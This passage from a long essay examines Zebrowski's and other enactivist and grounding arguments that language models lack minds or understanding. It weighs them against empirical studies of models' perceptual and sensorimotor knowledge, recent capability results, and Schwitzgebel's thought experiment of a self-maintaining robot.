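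Zebrowski commits to very little about the distant future. She writes that the computer may or may not be the most promising system so far for modelling consciousness, and that people may turn out to be fundamentally "not the kind of thing a computer could be". She wants researchers to keep asking whether a conscious machine is possible, and how and why. Her public message is therefore more limited than the slogan "machines can't think". She would reject that slogan both because she grants machines intelligence and because she leaves open whether they could be conscious.

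### Who takes the blame

Zebrowski also has a moral reason for resisting talk of machine minds. She describes most current AI as biased "probability machines with specialties in plagiarism", and says these systems are harming minorities and oppressed people. She says that suggesting they have minds would be "an ethical disaster", because it would shift blame to the systems from the people who make them and from lawmakers who don't understand them well enough to regulate them. For example, a bank whose program wrongly turns down black applicants could avoid blame by saying "the AI decided".

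The danger is real, but it has no bearing on whether the program has a mind. Even if the program had one, that would not excuse anyone, just as owners are responsible for their dogs' bites even though dogs have minds. Zebrowski's argument is best taken as advice on how to talk about chatbots while the evidence for machine minds is so poor. It is unclear whether the advice works. Stone also varied whether the news story that participants read described the model in human terms or as computation, and this had no effect on the mental capacities they ascribed to it.

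In the joint paper, Dietrich and colleagues also see a moral risk in building a machine with a human-like psychology, because it could suffer and would probably fear death. They think it would be wrong to build one out of curiosity, just as boredom is a bad reason to have a baby, and that building one to do unpleasant work would amount to building a slave. They want developers to aim instead for machines that differ from people, make up for human weaknesses, and can work with people in a team. Such a machine would need some grasp of its teammates' minds and some capacity to care about their goals. Dietrich and colleagues think current systems have these abilities only in rudimentary form, if at all.

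### Work since the essay

In August 2024 Zebrowski moderated a panel on how people relate to robots. Aarhus University's *Getting comfortable with robots* describes her recent work as an attempt to reconcile embodied and enactive theories of mind with the problems of anthropomorphism in humanoid robots. For several later pieces that bear on chatbots or AI in daily life, Beloit College gives titles without abstracts:

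- "How Not to Collaborate with Large Language Models", a chapter from 2025 with a subtitle about the "current impossibility" of social cognition with AI
- "Hell is Other Robots: Participatory Sense-Making and GenAI", a talk at the University of Twente in July 2025
- "Emotion-As-Value: Enactive Challenges for Machine Consciousness", a talk in Barcelona the same month
- "I'm Afraid HAL Can't Do That", a piece from 2025 with a subtitle denying that smart homes are "that kind of existential threat"
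- "We're Using AI for Stupid and Unnecessary Reasons: What if we just stopped?", an opinion piece in the *Detroit Free Press* of 13 January 2025

The chapter's subtitle states a conclusion and limits it to the present, but doesn't give reasons. The list shows that she has applied participatory sense-making to generative AI, but it doesn't show how.

Bloomsbury published the second edition of *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence*, by Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2026), on 8 January 2026. Its authors are the same five who wrote the joint paper. The first edition came out in 2021, and its abstract on PhilPeople described the old "AI wars" between philosophers and engineers as "mostly quiet now". The second edition adds a part on how generative models have revived those wars, with one chapter on representation and semantics in language models and another on whether these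 models have changed the debate about consciousness.

### The comparison with Watson

Zebrowski also comes close to making a forecast in the essay. She compares the excitement over ChatGPT to the reception of Watson, the IBM system that beat the champion Ken Jennings on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. At the time, journalists expected AI to transform every business and all of education. Many philosophers of AI predicted that Watson would fall short, she writes, "just as many of us are unimpressed with ChatGPT".

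They were right about Watson, whose skill at answering quiz clues did not carry over to medicine. IBM offered Watson to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment, and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a version that it never used on patients. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

The skills of language models have transferred much more widely. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Its score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal, and Google's Gemini Deep Think matched it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness* cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that the best models can complete programming tasks twice as long every few months, and adds that models now score near the maximum on all but the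 toughest official benchmarks.

The comparison with Watson was therefore wrong as a forecast of what this technology could do. It was meant to show where the excitement would lead, and Watson never led to comparable success in mathematics and programming. This holds even though Zebrowski was judging the ChatGPT of early 2024, and even though such success doesn't show that businesses and schools have changed.

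The results don't count against her claim about minds in the same way. She had already granted that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human without being conscious, so she never treated mathematical ability as evidence of a mind. The results also don't show that the model takes part in language as people do. A computer can check a proof whether or not its writer had anything at stake, and tone, timing and personal stakes may matter less to getting the right result in mathematics than in any other human activity.

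They do weaken some of the supporting material. A calculator carries out a procedure that its designers already understood. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and revise programs, found a procedure that nobody had given it for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. The procedure needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. "Dull" is the wrong word for that, and Zebrowski's remark that AI remains interesting only as a way to study consciousness is no longer believable, if it ever was. The joint paper cited GPT-3's "easily revealed lack of semantic knowledge" as a sign that the model's world was made of word correlations. Such mistakes are weak evidence about much more capable later models, so the case now has to rest on how the models work and what they lack.

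Success of this kind also raises the question of what consciousness is for if AI systems don't have it. The biologist Richard Dawkins, quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective, asked this after long conversations with the chatbot Claude, and Zebrowski's essay doesn't answer it. An enactivist could say that consciousness helps a living creature look after itself, which nobody needs to do to prove a theorem. If a machine without experience can find new mathematical methods, then mathematical discovery doesn't require experience, even if human mathematicians always have it. Learning this from a machine would fit Zebrowski's hope that AI will teach people about their own minds.

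## Evidence and replies, 2021 to 2026

The best-known argument that text is not enough for understanding is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and gradually learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands or anything else the two people write about. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. When she reports that she has built a coconut catapult, it can send the sort of praise her friend used to send. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with a few sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

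They define meaning as the relation between what people write and what they intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn that relation.

The story combines a prediction with a definition. The prediction has failed for language models. When Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, it produced nonsense, but today's chatbots give sensible advice. They were trained on far more than small talk between two people, including a good deal of text about bears. Bender and Koller can still reply that the advice originally came from people who knew about bears, and that it only helps a reader who knows what a stick is. They would then be defending the definition, which no amount of good advice could count against.

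Nobody appears to have published a reply that names Zebrowski, but others in a wider debate have objected to views she shares. Many of their objections target the grounding argument, the claim that words mean nothing to a system without sensorimotor experience.

### Colour and direction from text alone

Researchers can measure how much text reveals about the world people see and touch. According to *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, if a text-trained model's concepts did not differ measurably from a grounded model's, there would be little basis for claiming that grounding matters.

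Early tests used colour. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, took the lists for 18 common colour terms from three text-only models and checked whether colours that look alike to people also had similar lists. The match was modest but better than chance. Violet, for instance, was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and grey. Even simple counts of which words occur near each other captured some of this structure, so the information was in the text.

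Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, went further by testing directions. They showed GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, and labelled some "north" or "east" according to the 1's position. Then they asked it to label grids with the 1 in the south or west. GPT-3's first answer was right 30% of the time, against 13% for guessing among the eight directions. To rule out memorised tables, Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the directions, so that "north" might mean right. Accuracy hardly changed, at 29%. When they assigned the labels at random, it fell to 8%. The smaller models they tested did no better than guessing.

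GPT-3 had learned from text how directions relate to one another, and a few examples were sometimes enough for it to map all of them onto a new world. Harnad's zebra example is similar, in that a few words connected to the senses can support many others. The experiment shows that a model could be easy to ground, but it did not ground GPT-3, because the "world" it used was itself text.

Some philosophers and psychologists think such relations are a large part of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to the system's other internal states, and that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. Bender and Koller would accept the same results but deny that these concern meaning at all.

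### Rating a flower by its smell

The most thorough test so far is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They had four models rate thousands of English words on 18 scales and compared the answers with existing ratings by more than 4,000 people. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not mention any particular sense or movement. Six were about the senses, including how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the legs or torso. The models at first responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked them what human beings experience.

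People also disagree with each other about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely two people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no sign that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
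|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Together the models reached the human level in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about how they move, or that concepts of movement depend more on actually moving.

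They also looked at whether exposure to images helps. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closest to vision, as would be expected if it does. A scale's closeness to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement. A preprint of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 on the visual scale, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 for actions with the foot or leg. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.) In the comparison between Google's two models, closeness to vision accounted for only about 26% of the variation. The models in each pair also differ in more than their exposure to images, and Gemini did not reach the human level on any sensory scale despite that exposure.

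These results support a modest grounding argument, that text is a poor source of some knowledge about sensing and moving. They are weaker evidence about meaning, because the researchers asked for a fact about people, and a model could know how much people use their noses to experience flowers without ever smelling anything. The four models also date from 2023.

### Newer models and robots

More recent work has narrowed the gap without giving a model a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extra training on human sensorimotor ratings. The correlation between its overall pattern of ratings for English words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings still raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. Training in a question-and-answer format helped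 much less when the model later had to give ratings, so it had not acquired a general sense of smell or touch that it could use in any task. The improvement also depended on the bodily experience of the people who supplied the ratings.

Exposure to images evidently doesn't guarantee human-like answers about what people see. GPT-4o-mini accepts pictures as well as text, yet before the extra training in Wu and colleagues' study, its visual ratings correlated at -0.08 with human ones.

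In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract words. In one task, the models listed whatever came to mind for each of 293 nouns. A person asked about "art" might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The models listed more verbal associations than people do, and fewer emotions and inner states. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97, but no model's correlation with the human pattern exceeded 0.37, and larger models did no better.

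When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked for ratings of how strongly words relate to things like colour, emotion or movement, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did do better. So the models have much of the information but don't use it as people do when answering freely. An embodied theorist could fairly say that we should expect this from a system that has learned about feelings from descriptions. But the figure of 0.97 compares groups of people, and repeated runs of a single model may be more like one person answering repeatedly, so some of the gap could come from a lack of variety. Different habits of association also don't amount to a failure to understand, since a lawyer and a poet may list different things for "justice" and both understand the word.

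Connecting a model to a robot is a more direct reply to the objection that language models lack bodies. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock. But *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that robots of this kind are only "weakly embodied" and inherit some of the problems of the older symbolic AI that Brooks rejected.

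Harnad still thinks that grounding requires a robot's capacity to act on the things its words are about. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he writes that language models pass the typed version of Turing's test by "cheating with a superhuman database of texts produced by grounded human heads". This explains how a model can advise people about bears without having encountered one. Better robots could meet Harnad's requirement, but they would not satisfy Zebrowski, for whom Pepper's sensors were not enough.

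### Sense-making without a living body

Language models' fluency is a bigger problem for enactivists than the models' ratings of flowers. Many enactivists thought that using language well required sense-making, and that only a living thing that has to keep itself alive could make sense of things. According to *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, enactivists must now accept either that language models make sense of things without a living body or that using language this well doesn't require sense-making.

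*Sense-Making Reconsidered* treats language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, whose embodiment comes through technology. Accepting this would require Zebrowski to revise her position. She and McGraw deny enactive autonomy even to Aibo, which has a body and a battery to look after. If a chatbot can make sense of things, either it has a kind of autonomy they overlooked or sense-making doesn't need autonomy. Conversations with chatbots might then count as participatory sense-making, and she could no longer use the autonomy argument to call chatbots' use of language "wildly different" from ours.

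The second option lets her keep her view of minds, but she would have to stop treating fluent language as evidence of a mind. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* raises a further problem with this option, which is that if linguistic skill can exist without any lived experience, it becomes harder to maintain that human thinking is bound up with lived experience. The paper makes this argument against a 2024 book by Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and the enactivist Evan Thompson, who hold that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant in a situation.

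Zebrowski's writings point towards the second option, since she already separates a calculator's intelligence from having a mind. The further drawback is also smaller than it looks. A child has to pay attention to get long division right, even though a calculator can do it without attention. Similarly, people may need sense-making to speak even if a machine can produce similar sentences by other means.

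A third possibility is that fluent language may depend on sense-making in the people who wrote the training text, even if the model does none of its own. This would explain why models need so much human writing, and it fits Harnad's remark about grounded heads. But enactivists could then no longer predict which linguistic tasks a machine without a life of its own will fail at.

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson defend the sceptical side and object to treating language models as agents at all. On this view, a model of language need not be a speaker, just as a weather model isn't wet. The comparison is a fair warning about the word "model", but it doesn't settle whether language models are agents, because a chatbot connected to other software can book a flight, whereas a weather model can't produce rain. Goddu and colleagues would need to say what such a chatbot lacks,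 and the obvious enactivist answer is that nothing is at stake for it.

### A robot that orders its own legs

The autonomy argument requires a system to have an existence of its own to maintain, and Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, asks why an AI system couldn't have one. He is replying to the neuroscientist Anil Seth and others who doubt that AI can be conscious because it lacks autopoiesis. An autopoietic system continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary, as a bacterium does with its membrane.

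Schwitzgebel's *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025) describes a solar-powered robot that walks towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its parts together, so it collapses without power. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, scans the delivery, rejects anything incompatible and swaps the part in. It has three processors and can eject a faulty one while the others keep running. Its plastic shell separates it from the world, and it finds cracks by detecting light inside. Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building such a robot with ordinary engineering.

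He also answers the obvious complaints:

- The robot depends on deliveries, but people depend on vitamins they can't make, and sometimes order them online.
- It replaces parts only now and then, whereas a cell never stops. Schwitzgebel therefore puts the robot in acid that constantly eats at its shell, and has it secrete fresh lacquer.
- It can't reproduce, but Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced autopoiesis, didn't require that.

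Maturana and Varela also wrote that machines with the same organisation can be made of different materials, which suggests that they might have accepted a robot.

The best enactivist answer is that the robot's processes keep its parts in place but do little to produce them. When a person swallows a vitamin, enzymes made by the person's body turn it into part of that body. The robot receives a finished leg from a factory that would go on making legs if the robot fell apart. A system that really produced itself would have to include much of the factory. Schwitzgebel can let the robot assemble its leg from three pieces, or make more and more of its own components, and at some point the objection will no longer apply. But it does show that his robot is less like a bacterium than it first appears.

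Saying that engineers gave the robot its needs would be a weaker answer, because evolution gave animals their needs and that doesn't make hunger any less real.

The robot is also imaginary. Its possibility refutes only the claim that no machine could ever be autonomous, which Zebrowski and McGraw do not make. Schwitzgebel suggests that a desktop computer might already count as autonomous, because it repels viruses and updates its own software. This is unconvincing on the enactive definition, because a computer can stop doing these things, sit unused for years and still work.

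If autonomy were enough for meaning, an existing chatbot would begin to mean what it produces as soon as an engineer installed it in the robot, even if it weren't connected to the repair system and used words exactly as before. An enactivist should say instead that self-maintenance has to shape how the system uses language. If the robot warns a companion that "the acid is too strong" because the acid is destroying its shell, then the acid is too strong for the robot itself. The robot with the soup thermometer had no such stake. But the installed chatbot could also explain the French Revolution, and the state of the robot's shell would have no effect on the explanation. Zebrowski's theory has to explain how a speaker's needs shape what they say about such distant subjects, in people as well as in robots.

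### Facts, definitions and the word "understand"

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) give an example of how people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which system understands. One program predicts how far an object will fall by looking up past observations in a table. Another computes the distance from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance. On one test, the table gets 83% right and the equation 76%. Someone who defines understanding by performance will say the table understands falling objects better, while someone who looks for the right internal structure will choose the equation, because it represents how distance depends on time.

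Chen and colleagues describe two requirements that someone might add to either definition, a suitable history and conscious experience, without choosing between the definitions. Under the grounding argument, the system must have acquired its words through contact with things, which is a requirement about history. The need to keep oneself going, which the autonomy argument relies on, is neither a history nor an experience, so it would have to be a third requirement.

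Experiments can show whether text-trained models can judge how much people use their hands, and whether images improve those judgements. The answers have already changed with newer models. No current chatbot would disintegrate if it stopped maintaining itself. Whether a system with good judgement but no needs "understands" depends on the definition. Autonomy matters to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot means "I'm sorry", but not to someone who cares only about reliable answers. The dispute over Schwitzgebel's robot is partly about facts and partly about definitions, because engineers could find out how much of itself a machine can make, but how much it needs to make depends on the definition.

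In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on language models, Durt and Krämer suggest that "understanding" may be the wrong concept and that talk of it confuses more than it clarifies. They prefer to ask how models use the patterns in human language to produce output that makes sense to people.

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs asked GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, and it described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer reads like a person's, but no person had those experiences. They argue that this is possible because people describe their experiences by reusing familiar phrases in new arrangements, much like someone making a collage. The phrases carry traces of the lives in which people used them. A model can learn these patterns and rearrange them again, and readers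 supply much of the missing context.

This explanation would suit Zebrowski because it accounts for fluent text without attributing a mind to the model. It also avoids Bender and Koller's sharp division between form and meaning, which makes the success of language models hard to explain. Durt and colleagues think that text records how people make sense of things, but incompletely and with distortions.

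Even without the word, some of the questions it was used to ask remain. A hospital considering a chatbot still needs to know whether it can handle an unusual patient, whatever that ability is called. "Patterns in human language" also explains some successes much better than others. It works well for a survey answer about anxiety, which thousands of people had written in similar words. It works less well for AlphaEvolve, which found a new way of multiplying matrices by writing programs, running them and keeping the ones that scored well, because those scores were not patterns in human writing.
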